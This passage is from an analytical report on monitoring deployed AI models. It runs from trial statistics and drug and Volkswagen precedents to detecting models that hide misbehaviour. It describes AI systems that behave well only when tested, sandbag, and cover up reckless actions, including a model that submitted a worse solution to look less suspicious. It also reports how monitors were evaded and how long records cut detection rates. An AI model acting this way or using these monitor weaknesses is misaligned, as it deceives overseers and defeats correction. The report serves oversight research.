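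A study that is too small can also give false reassurance. Suppose a developer follows 100,000 people in each group and finds the same rate of losses in both. The 95 per cent confidence interval would still allow an increase of nearly 0.09 percentage points. Among ten million users, that would be about 8,700 extra people losing a large sum each year. If a safety case cites a trial that found "no significant difference", it should therefore state the largest harm the trial could have missed.

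Comparing two versions also leaves a gap like the one in VIGOR. If both versions flatter people equally, their users will suffer equally and the trial will find no difference. If users of the new version fare worse, the developer might argue that the old one was unusually good for people. Adding a group that uses a deliberately blunt assistant, or none, would help settle the question.

Some people will object to experimenting on users without their consent. The objection is weaker when the developer doesn't know which version is better and was going to release the update gradually anyway. If there is already good reason to think that one version does serious harm, the objection is stronger, and the developer should restrict that version rather than wait for a result.

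### Trials that follow people over time

Researchers can recruit volunteers and ask them directly how they are doing. This makes it possible to detect small changes with far fewer people, because everyone has a score for loneliness or satisfaction while only a few suffer a rare misfortune. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the number needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

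For a difference of 0.2, this gives 392 people per group. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of about that size in satisfaction with real-life social interactions, using four groups that averaged 341 people.

In an earlier trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not randomise how much people used it, so this comparison cannot establish that heavier use caused those differences.

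That finding does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not test whether using one at all helped or harmed people. Ibrahim and colleagues did include such a group.

Three or four weeks is short compared with the 18 months rofecoxib's effect took to appear. Long trials are expensive, and people drop out of them, perhaps especially those who are doing badly. Researchers can reduce the cost by keeping participants' details and original group assignments, with permission to contact them again. The DES trial of the early 1950s is a precedent for later follow-up. Researchers traced daughters of women from both groups, 414 exposed and 393 unexposed, and data on these daughters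 became part of the evidence for harms that nobody had thought to look for when the trial began.

Researchers also need to know what a change in a survey score means. They can measure a small fall in average satisfaction without learning whether anybody lost a friend. They should name the outcomes they care about in advance, so that they can't pick whichever of 20 scores happened to change.

### Measuring behaviour in real conversations

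Software can search millions of conversations for worrying behaviour without a person reading them. Dai and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, Clio, which sorts a batch of transcripts into groups and has Claude label each group. Analysts see patterns rather than individual users' words.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a method of this kind on 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or push them to act against their own values. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Examples included Claude endorsing users' beliefs that others were persecuting them, and writing whole personal messages that users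 seemed to send unchanged.

These are estimates of risky behaviour, and the harm is only "potential" because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. They also found that such conversations became more common over time, but the model may have changed or people may have brought it more personal problems. Comparing versions on similar conversations in the same month would help separate the two explanations.

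OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many of these people would have been in distress without it. They are most useful as a baseline for judging later versions.

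Estimates of rare conditions are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI warned. Suppose seven in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and a classifier recognises nine-tenths of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users. It will flag about 16 users in every 10,000, of whom about ten will be false alarms. A slight change in the classifier could therefore be mistaken for a change in how many users show signs of psychosis.

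Behaviour that is more common is much easier to track. To detect a rise in flattering answers from 5 to 6 per cent, with the same error rates as before, a developer needs about 8,200 conversations from each version, compared with the 3.9 million people per group needed to detect the losses. Developers could make this comparison for every update and save long trials for cases where the behaviour has changed.

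Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend treating such monitoring as a formal test. The team decides beforehand how much deterioration, *τ*, it will accept. If *M*₀ is the model's performance at release and *M*₁ its performance now, the test looks for evidence that:

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ*

The proposal covers models that predict diagnoses and similar outcomes, and leaves language models aside. But the discipline would be useful for them too, because it prevents a team from deciding after the fact that a bad result was too small to matter.

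Repeated testing needs a correction for false alarms. If a developer tests fresh data every week with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent. People would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control the overall rate of false alarms when many tests run continuously.

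### Graders that miss the same things

Most conversation analysis uses one AI model to grade another, often from the same developer. If both were trained on similar data and similar human ratings, the grader may score subtle flattery as politeness.

If the grader misses a larger share of cases in the new version, a deterioration can look like an improvement. Suppose the old version flatters users in 5 per cent of answers and the grader recognises 80 per cent of these cases. The new version flatters them in 8 per cent, but more subtly, and the grader recognises only 40 per cent. The measured rate falls from 4.0 to 3.2 per cent.

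Human reviewers can check for this by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones the grader passed. Reading only the flagged conversations reveals false alarms but not misses. The reviewers should repeat the check for each model version, because a grader that worked well on one version may not work well on the next. Reviewers have blind spots too, so it is better to ask them a specific question, such as whether the assistant left out a weakness in the user's plan, than to ask whether an answer was good.

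User ratings can be misleading, as they were before the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. If a developer measures benefit by user satisfaction, a manipulative model may score higher than a non-manipulative one.

### Pooling small reports

Pooled complaints, which Dai and colleagues call aggregated individual reporting, also allow comparisons between versions and between groups of users. Under their proposal, the administrator decides which patterns in the reports lead to action and what that action is.

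Many complaint systems handle reports only one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in the complaints led to further enforcement or new laws, although academics have found worrying trends in the same data. The US vaccine reporting system, by contrast, is used to find events reported unusually often after a particular vaccine.

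People other than the user can report problems with AI products. Someone who enjoys an assistant's flattery won't complain about it, but their partner might. Dai and colleagues imagine a report from someone whose partner the model has been calling a "chosen one" for two weeks. They also mention Reddit discussions in which people described delusions that seemed to have developed over weeks of using ChatGPT. Such a belief is distinctive, as the DES tumour was, so a few dozen similar accounts could reveal a problem that would not show up in statistics on general wellbeing.

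A developer could also calculate the number of reports per million users of each version, a rate that drug regulators can seldom work out. The comparison would still be rough, because a news story or a more visible report button can change how many people complain. Dai and colleagues note that some groups may report more readily than others. A low number of reports from one group may mean only that its members don't use the form, so somebody would need to check a sample of users who did not complain.

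### Separate baselines for different users

An average can hide serious harm to a small group. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Analysts later found that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner by breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start.

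Breaking down the figures also makes some harms much easier to detect. Suppose an assistant doubles the risk of a large financial loss from 1 to 2 per cent for a vulnerable 1 per cent of its users and leaves the risk for everyone else at 1 per cent. The overall rate rises only from 1.00 to 1.01 per cent, so a study of all users would need nearly 16 million people in each group to detect the change. A study of only the vulnerable users would need about 2,300 in each group.

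It is hard to know which users to look at. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult. They divide users into six stages of life and suggest different measurements for each. For example, they would measure how hard it is for adolescents to stop a conversation and how their time with the AI compares with their time with people, and how older adults respond to persuasive or authoritative messages. Nobody has yet shown that this scheme predicts harm, but it gives developers a reasonable list of groups to start with.

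Developers should choose the groups before they see the data. If they test 100 groups at the 5 per cent level, about five will appear to suffer harm by chance. A strict correction for 100 tests would raise the number needed in the example from 2,300 to about 5,500 per group, which is still manageable. But a developer may not know which users are vulnerable, and finding out could require it to collect sensitive information about their health, age or finances.

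### Finding people to compare

Comparing users with non-users becomes harder as AI spreads, because people who still avoid chatbots may be older, poorer or more sceptical than those who use them. If non-users make better decisions, the reason may be their scepticism rather than the absence of AI.

One solution is to offer a change at random and let people decide whether to accept it. A developer could suggest a blunter style of answer to half its users, then compare everyone who received the suggestion with everyone who did not. This preserves the benefit of randomisation even though users choose their own settings. But if only one person in ten accepts, the average effect shrinks tenfold and the study needs about 100 times as many people, or nearly 400 million in each group instead of 3.9 million.

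Researchers can also compare places or periods with different levels of use. *The Tell-Tale Heart* did this for rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib. At two Boston hospitals, stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5 per cent while rofecoxib was on sale, and they closely tracked national prescription rates for the two drugs. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern, which makes a general change in hospital use a less likely explanation. But other changes in those years, such as in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks, could have produced the same result. This kind of evidence can justify a closer look but is too weak to measure the harm.

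The best time to arrange a comparison is before release, while no one has been exposed. Hospitals and employers can do this without the developer's help. A hospital that plans to introduce an assistant in 20 departments could draw lots to decide which ten receive it first, and measure the staff's unaided work in all 20 before and after those ten receive it. The study would need to include more staff than one that assigned people individually, because colleagues in the same department tend to be alike.

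The model may also change during the study. If a developer updates an assistant three times in six months, the trial measures the average effect of several versions, and researchers cannot tell which one did the harm. They can ask the developer to keep one version available to participants. If the developer refuses, they can record the dates of the changes. A trial of a frozen model gives clearer results for that model, but most people may be using something else by the time the results arrive. Developers need to decide which findings still apply. For example, if the trial shows that a given level of flattery harms people, they can measure whether the current version flatters people as much.

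### Who holds the data

Only the developer can assign updates to accounts at random, and it usually has the conversations as well, but its records are often incomplete. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) explain in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that a company that builds an app on somebody else's model receives the app users' data, and that the company hosting the model may also process the data, subject to promises of confidentiality. If people run an openly released model on their own computers, perhaps nobody has the records.

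Other organizations usually hold the data on outcomes, such as health services for illness and banks for financial losses. The FDA faced a similar problem with medicines and created Sentinel, a network that held medical and pharmacy data on 178 million people by 2016, according to Patadia and colleagues. An equivalent for AI would have to link health or financial records to records of people's chatbot use, which many would consider far more intrusive than a list of prescriptions. Researchers could ask for consent, but people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

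Governments could begin with less sensitive information. Stein and colleagues suggest asking companies how much people use their models in each region, industry and type of application. They point out that Britain's statistics office can already require businesses to answer surveys. Regional totals would be too coarse to detect subtle manipulation, but they would help researchers find places with different levels of exposure.

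Developers also have an interest in the result. Williams and Scurrell call evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety", partly because slow, hard-to-trace harms are the easiest to put off investigating. That claim is too sweeping to justify ignoring developers' findings, since OpenAI's mental-health estimates and the study of Claude conversations were both unflattering to the companies that published them. But outsiders can't tell which other analyses a company ran and didn't publish.

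It would be sensible for the developer to handle the random assignment and an independent team to do the analysis. Before the study starts, both would publish the outcomes they will measure, the size of effect they want to detect and when they will report. The independent team would receive the results for both groups directly, without waiting for the developer's interpretation. In VIGOR, a company-run trial of rofecoxib, the excess of heart attacks was visible in the data within about a year of the drug's approval. The trial's report attributed the difference to the comparison drug, and rofecoxib stayed on sale for four more years.

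## Looking for behaviour the model conceals

Comparing two versions of a model works only if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cuts corners in 10 per cent of the tasks that give it the chance, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see it cut corners in only 1 per cent of them:

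measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised) = 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

Suppose the previous version also scored 1 per cent but recognised only half the tests, so its true rate was 2 per cent. The testers would report no change, although the new version cuts corners five times as often.

Comparing what happens to users would still work, because people lose money through bad advice whether or not anybody is testing the model. But no bank or hospital keeps records that would reveal sabotage of safety research, so someone has to detect the sabotage itself.

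### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, at up to 40 times the legal limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes the case in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

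The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds and nobody needs to steer it, so software can easily recognise the test.

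Car makers had to retest vehicles after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) told the US Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither programme had indicated a problem with the Volkswagens. The cars would also have passed any further tests of the same kind.

Outsiders made the discovery. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had heard that some European diesel cars passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It paid West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drive them around California. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

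*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported road tests of two Volkswagens and a BMW. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The BMW exceeded it only on hilly rural roads. Yet both Volkswagens passed the California regulator's standard laboratory test. On a long drive between California and Washington State, one of them averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, about 16 times the 0.016 grams it emitted in the laboratory.

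The researchers had also made the innocent explanations less likely. They checked each car for fault codes before choosing it and started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. But they tested only three cars and warned against drawing general conclusions.

Regulators needed another 16 months to establish the cause. According to Yacobucci, Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The California Air Resources Board's (CARB) *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the company admitted to the device in September 2015, after CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

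No doctor could have attributed a particular death to these cars, so researchers had to estimate deaths from the extra pollution. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the excess emissions between 2008 and 2015 caused 59 early deaths in the United States, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 150. It also estimated that fixing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 more. *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimated that one year's excess emissions caused 5 to 50 deaths.

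The harm in Europe was larger. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) reports that 11 million cars were affected worldwide, about 2.6 million of them in Germany. It attributes an estimated 1,200 premature deaths across Europe to the cars in Germany alone. About 60 per cent of the cost of those deaths fell outside Germany, so a regulator who counted only domestic deaths would have missed most of that cost.

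The EPA issued its violation notice before any of these estimates appeared. It didn't need a count of deaths because the law limited exhaust emissions, and anyone with the right instrument could show that the cars exceeded the limit. Similarly, a reviewer can show that a model has breached its safety case without counting harms if the case states a limit on the model's behaviour rather than promising only an absence of harm.

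### How a model differs from a car

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so some employees knew about it and investigators had code to look for. The company also had a motive, because weaker emissions controls could allow better performance or fuel economy, as Yacobucci notes.

A model could come to behave well only when tested, without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists several ways training can accidentally cause misalignment. For example, a training task may directly reward cheating, a minor bad habit may spread to other situations and become worse, or the model may keep some pattern from the text it first learned from. Engineers could not report the problem in any of these cases because they would not know about it.

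Some of these accidents involve no concealment. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which the model pursues bad aims across most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. A model with context-dependent misalignment might pass every test without concealing anything, because no tester created the situation in which it misbehaves. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous but also easier for auditors to find.

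AI testing has no exact equivalent of the road test that exposed Volkswagen's emissions software. An instrument in the exhaust pipe measures nitrogen oxides whatever the software is doing, but no instrument measures sabotage. Volkswagen's software also relied on only a few inputs to detect a test, so driving the car on a road was enough to defeat it. A language model can draw on everything in its input, and might recognise even a new kind of test.

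### Tests that the model may recognise

METR doubted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were sensitive enough, partly because the model could recognise them as tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three ways of dealing with this evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's main way of dealing with the model recognising tests was to examine how it behaved in real work inside the company. Real work involves no test, but it also presents fewer strange or extreme situations than artificial scenarios do. Anthropic also made its artificial scenarios more realistic by connecting them to working tools on isolated computers, in some cases with copies of its own code and past users' sessions. It did not measure how much realism this added.

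In the third method, researchers identify the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, suppress them, and run the tests again. If the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, its behaviour should get much worse. When Anthropic tried this, it found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but little change in deception and power-seeking.

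This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that suppressing the signals would expose a model whose good behaviour depended on them. It also did not use the method in its most realistic tests. A developer could check whether the method works by training a model to misbehave only when it does not recognise a test, then seeing whether suppression makes it misbehave in tests.

### Audits with planted faults

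Developers can test a whole audit in the same way, by holding an auditing game. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model had a hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in how its training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent, and all four were looking for the same flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another exercise, with models that underperform on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues report that investigators could not identify these models just by prompting them and reading the answers.

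Human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat a test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with an AI investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to examine, covering four variants of each of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered their users, some deferred to users who were wrong, and others favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

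The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rate for several sets of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Runs in which it identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
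| Conversation, plus adjustments to the model's internal computations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words another AI had written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

Some of the extra tools made the investigator worse. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports. The investigator also relied too heavily on the automated summaries and explored less on its own.

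The investigator's success rate varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had then been penalised in further training for confessing. For this group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

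The success rate also depended on the behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who were wrong in only 17. An auditor who relied on conversation alone would often miss deference, just as users do. The automated summaries raised the figure for deference to 41 of 64, even though they lowered the success rate overall. An auditor with several methods should probably use them separately and pool the findings.

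In one respect, these success rates overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and could easily give the developer ten suspicions that are all wrong. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a more capable one might do better on the same 56.

Anthropic has run four exercises to test the auditing methods it relies on. The first was the one by Marks and colleagues. In the second, an automated auditor identified seven of ten models instructed to behave oddly. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which could pass for a lack of ability. The third used four models that had become misaligned through realistic training, and the auditor rated all of them as less aligned than ordinary versions. In the fourth, a person working with an automated auditor identified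 three saboteurs and did not accuse either of two innocent models.

The audit failed in the latest exercise. Anthropic had trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions that shared a file of notes. The auditors never created those conditions. No one at Anthropic used the model that way at the time either, so a real model with the same fault would have done no harm until someone introduced a tool that kept such notes. A fault like this could stay inactive through the audit and the first months of deployment, then appear because the customer changed how it used the model.

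### What the detection rate does to an estimate

Planted faults also allow a developer to correct the upper limit on undetected misbehaviour. Suppose that colleagues slip 50 conversations containing known misbehaviour into the stream that reviewers read, and the reviewers flag 20. The estimated detection rate is:

*d* = 20 / 50 = 0.40

With only 50 planted cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 28 to 54 per cent. If the same reviewers then read a million real conversations and find nothing, the rule of three gives an upper limit of:

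3 / (1,000,000 × 0.40) = 7.5 per million

This limit of 7.5 per million is 2.5 times what it would be if reviewers missed nothing. A service with a billion conversations a week could have up to 7,500 undetected cases a week. Given the uncertainty in *d*, that upper limit could be as low as 5,600 or as high as nearly 11,000. Planting 500 cases instead of 50 would narrow the interval for *d* to about 36 to 44 per cent, if reviewers still found two in five.

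The same reasoning applies to an audit of a whole model, using Bayes' rule. An assessor might start with a 10 per cent estimate that the model has a hidden flaw, and then the audit finds nothing. The estimate should fall to about 4.5 per cent if the audit would catch 58 per cent of such flaws, but only to about 8 per cent if it would catch 22 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditors never report a flaw that isn't there.

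All of this depends on real faults being as easy to find as planted ones, and they may well be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal computations. A fault that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. Investigators in an exercise also know there is a fault to find, and researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of.

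Real misbehaviour might instead be easier to detect than planted misbehaviour, because researchers often train planted faults to resist discovery, while a model might have no skill at hiding a fault that arose by accident. But Anthropic says it made a serious effort to hide the flaw in only one of its major exercises. Neither argument is decisive, so it would be prudent to repeat the calculation with a lower detection rate. If reviewers notice real misbehaviour half as often as planted misbehaviour, the limit in the example doubles to 15 per million.

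### Inspecting internal computations

A model that conceals something in its answers must still compute it, and researchers have several tools for examining that computation. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into features that a person can often interpret, such as "government regulation". An activation oracle is another AI model that describes the activity in plain language.

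In one group of Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The investigator found it in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when it could see features from a sparse autoencoder, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with the best conversational tools, which don't look inside the model.

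Across the whole set of models, the results were less encouraging. Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points for models whose training had penalised confession. A safety case that cites an internal inspection that found no fault should therefore state which kinds of planted fault the method has found before, and how the models containing them were trained.

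The difficulty was often in interpreting the evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder returned a good clue: features about the format of competitive programming tests. The investigator never worked out what the clue meant and kept asking general questions about puzzles. Human experts might have done better, but there would be far more output than they could read.

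### Reading the logs of real use

Logs record what the model did during real work, so reviewing them doesn't require a test that the model finds convincing. Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check a large share of the work Mythos Preview did inside the company. The flagged records were then filtered, and researchers read about 50 of them a week.

This monitoring flagged the bug-writing model that the audit had missed, which is a good reason to use both methods. It also revealed several cases of dishonesty by Mythos Preview that nobody had otherwise noticed.

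Anthropic tested the monitoring more thoroughly than it had for the previous model. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get harmful actions past it. Of ten moderately difficult strategies, the first version of the monitor stopped five, and an improved version stopped about seven and a half, counting partial successes. The employee's best strategy got past both versions almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover the worst weaknesses on its own, because it did not name them when researchers asked it to guess.

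The monitor also catches less misbehaviour in long records. It caught 87 per cent of one set of difficult cases. When researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless material (about the length of a long novel) before the misbehaviour, it caught 63 per cent. When they also put the same amount after it, the rate fell to 32 per cent. Anthropic says this last test is less like its real system, which checks a record many times as it grows. But a model has the most freedom in long tasks, so a detection rate measured on short records may be too optimistic.

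Anthropic tested the filtering that follows by adding five transcripts of simulated attacks to a day's real traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. With so few cases, the true share of such attacks that would reach them could be anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent.

In April 2026 the system did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Separate software monitored the training, and Anthropic kept logs of all the training episodes and most of the evaluations for later investigation. This means that a long time could pass before an event was discovered. Claude models later took harmful actions on the real internet during cybersecurity evaluations.

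### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it. The argument for relying on this is that a model can do only limited reasoning without writing the steps down, so a model plotting something that takes many steps would have to leave a record of it.

The argument fails if the written reasoning doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Anthropic checked this by replacing the reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. Mythos Preview did just as well, so it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words, at least in mathematics. It also did slightly better with meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, which suggests that it can do some work unconnected with the text. Anthropic considers this kind of work too simple to support an elaborate plan.

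A model might also plan openly but learn to leave certain things out. On Anthropic's test of secret side tasks, the rate of undetected success in cases with long written reasoning rose from about zero in earlier models to about 3.8 per cent in Mythos Preview, which is still low. In another test, an investigator tried to talk models into revealing a secret password, and no recent model kept it reliably over long conversations.

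Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error let the scoring software see Mythos Preview's reasoning in 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic does not know whether this made a significant difference. Even so, the error gives anyone relying on the written reasoning slightly less reason to trust it. A later section considers loss of visibility as a trigger for reopening the safety case.

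Monitors can also misjudge reasoning that they can see. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 96 per cent of reasoning from attempts at the secret side task, but only 72 per cent of short passages from a model playing a misaligned character. It sometimes let a passage through because the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

The biggest gap is in detecting simple misconduct. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not require much step-by-step reasoning. A researcher who wants to do a slightly worse job doesn't need a written plan, and perhaps a model doesn't either. Written reasoning is therefore less useful for detecting deliberately poor safety research than for detecting an elaborate attack.

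### Telling concealment from oversight

When misbehaviour comes to light late, it is often because nobody was looking, though people tend to assume that the model hid it. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs from Anthropic's computing cluster by mistake, and it did not conceal either deletion. A monitor flagged both, but the next stage of filtering did not pass them to a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed that stage to look for more dangerous behaviour.

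Other cases look more like concealment. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to cover up what they had done. People inside Anthropic had used these versions widely, and some outside customers had tried them. During one test of research ability, Mythos Preview had several solutions that scored unfairly well, and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

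The repair depends on why the misbehaviour went undetected. If nobody looked, the developer can extend the monitoring and search its old logs, which should still be accurate. If the model hid what it did, the developer also has to doubt any evidence that the model wrote or could have altered, including the model's own reports of its actions. In either case, the probability of detection was lower than the developer assumed in the safety case.

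The Volkswagen investigation suggests a way to distinguish concealment from an honest mistake. The company first blamed a software fault, which could have accounted for high emissions on the road but could not easily explain why the emissions controls came on under precisely the conditions of the federal test. With a model, a researcher can repeat a task many times and change only the detail that suggests someone is watching. An honest mistake should occur about as often either way. If the behaviour becomes much rarer when the model has reason to think someone is watching, the developer should suspect concealment.

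### Insiders and outside researchers

Volkswagen employees could have told regulators about the company's software because employees had written it. An AI developer's staff may not know what their model is hiding, but they do know how good the search for it was. An employee could report that an audit had missed a fault planted to test it, or that nobody had read the monitor's flags for a month. Either fact would undermine a safety case that relied on that audit or monitor.

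Outside researchers who want to examine a commercial model usually depend on its developer for access. The West Virginia researchers, by contrast, needed only cars, instruments and a road, and Volkswagen could not stop them. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation identified the hidden behaviour in about a third of runs, and the tools that did better required more control over the model than a chat window gives. A developer that wants a credible outside audit would have to provide that control.

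According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company showed unpublished evidence to METR, an outside organisation, and to an internal team that stress-tests its safety work. Both agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk but doubted parts of its argument, and Anthropic published their reviews alongside the report.

Full publication carries a risk here that it did not carry for cars. Anthropic withheld details of its monitoring's weaknesses partly because a future model might learn them from its training data or a web search. That is a fair reason, but customers and the public then cannot judge the weaknesses themselves and have to rely on reviewers who have seen the details and are free to publish their disagreement.

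## What current rules and developer policies accept as grounds

An employee or outside reviewer who learns that an audit missed a planted fault has good reason to want the safety case reopened. Whether anyone must reopen it depends on the law where the developer sells the model and on what the developer has promised. Most legal duties start only when somebody has suffered harm. The main exception is a European code of practice, which requires developers to reassess a model if their reasons for calling it safe have become doubtful.

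### Legal duties that start with harm

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to report such incidents. Article 55 requires the same of providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most advanced models on the market.

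Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a provider's system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the incident or malfunction. The causal link can be indirect and can include a human decision. For example, if a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on that reading and the patient comes to serious harm, the provider must report a serious incident.

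The word "probably" causes more difficulty. In the earlier example of missing security checks, the model made the difference in only one in three flawed programs, so a provider that applied the draft's test to each program separately could always conclude that it had nothing to report.

The harm must also be serious. The draft counts a psychological illness if it keeps someone from significant activities of daily life. The small fall in satisfaction with other people that Ibrahim and colleagues measured is far below that threshold.

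The draft leaves more room for statistical evidence where fundamental rights are concerned. It treats only large-scale interference with those rights as reportable, and one of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. An investigator would usually discover such discrimination by comparing groups of applicants, so a statistical pattern can be enough to establish this kind of incident. But the provider would have to identify a law that the pattern broke, which would be hard for flattery or poor safety research.

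The draft covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models, although the definition in Article 3(49) applies to both. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). In May 2026 the European Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still had only the draft. The EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

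### What an incident report must contain

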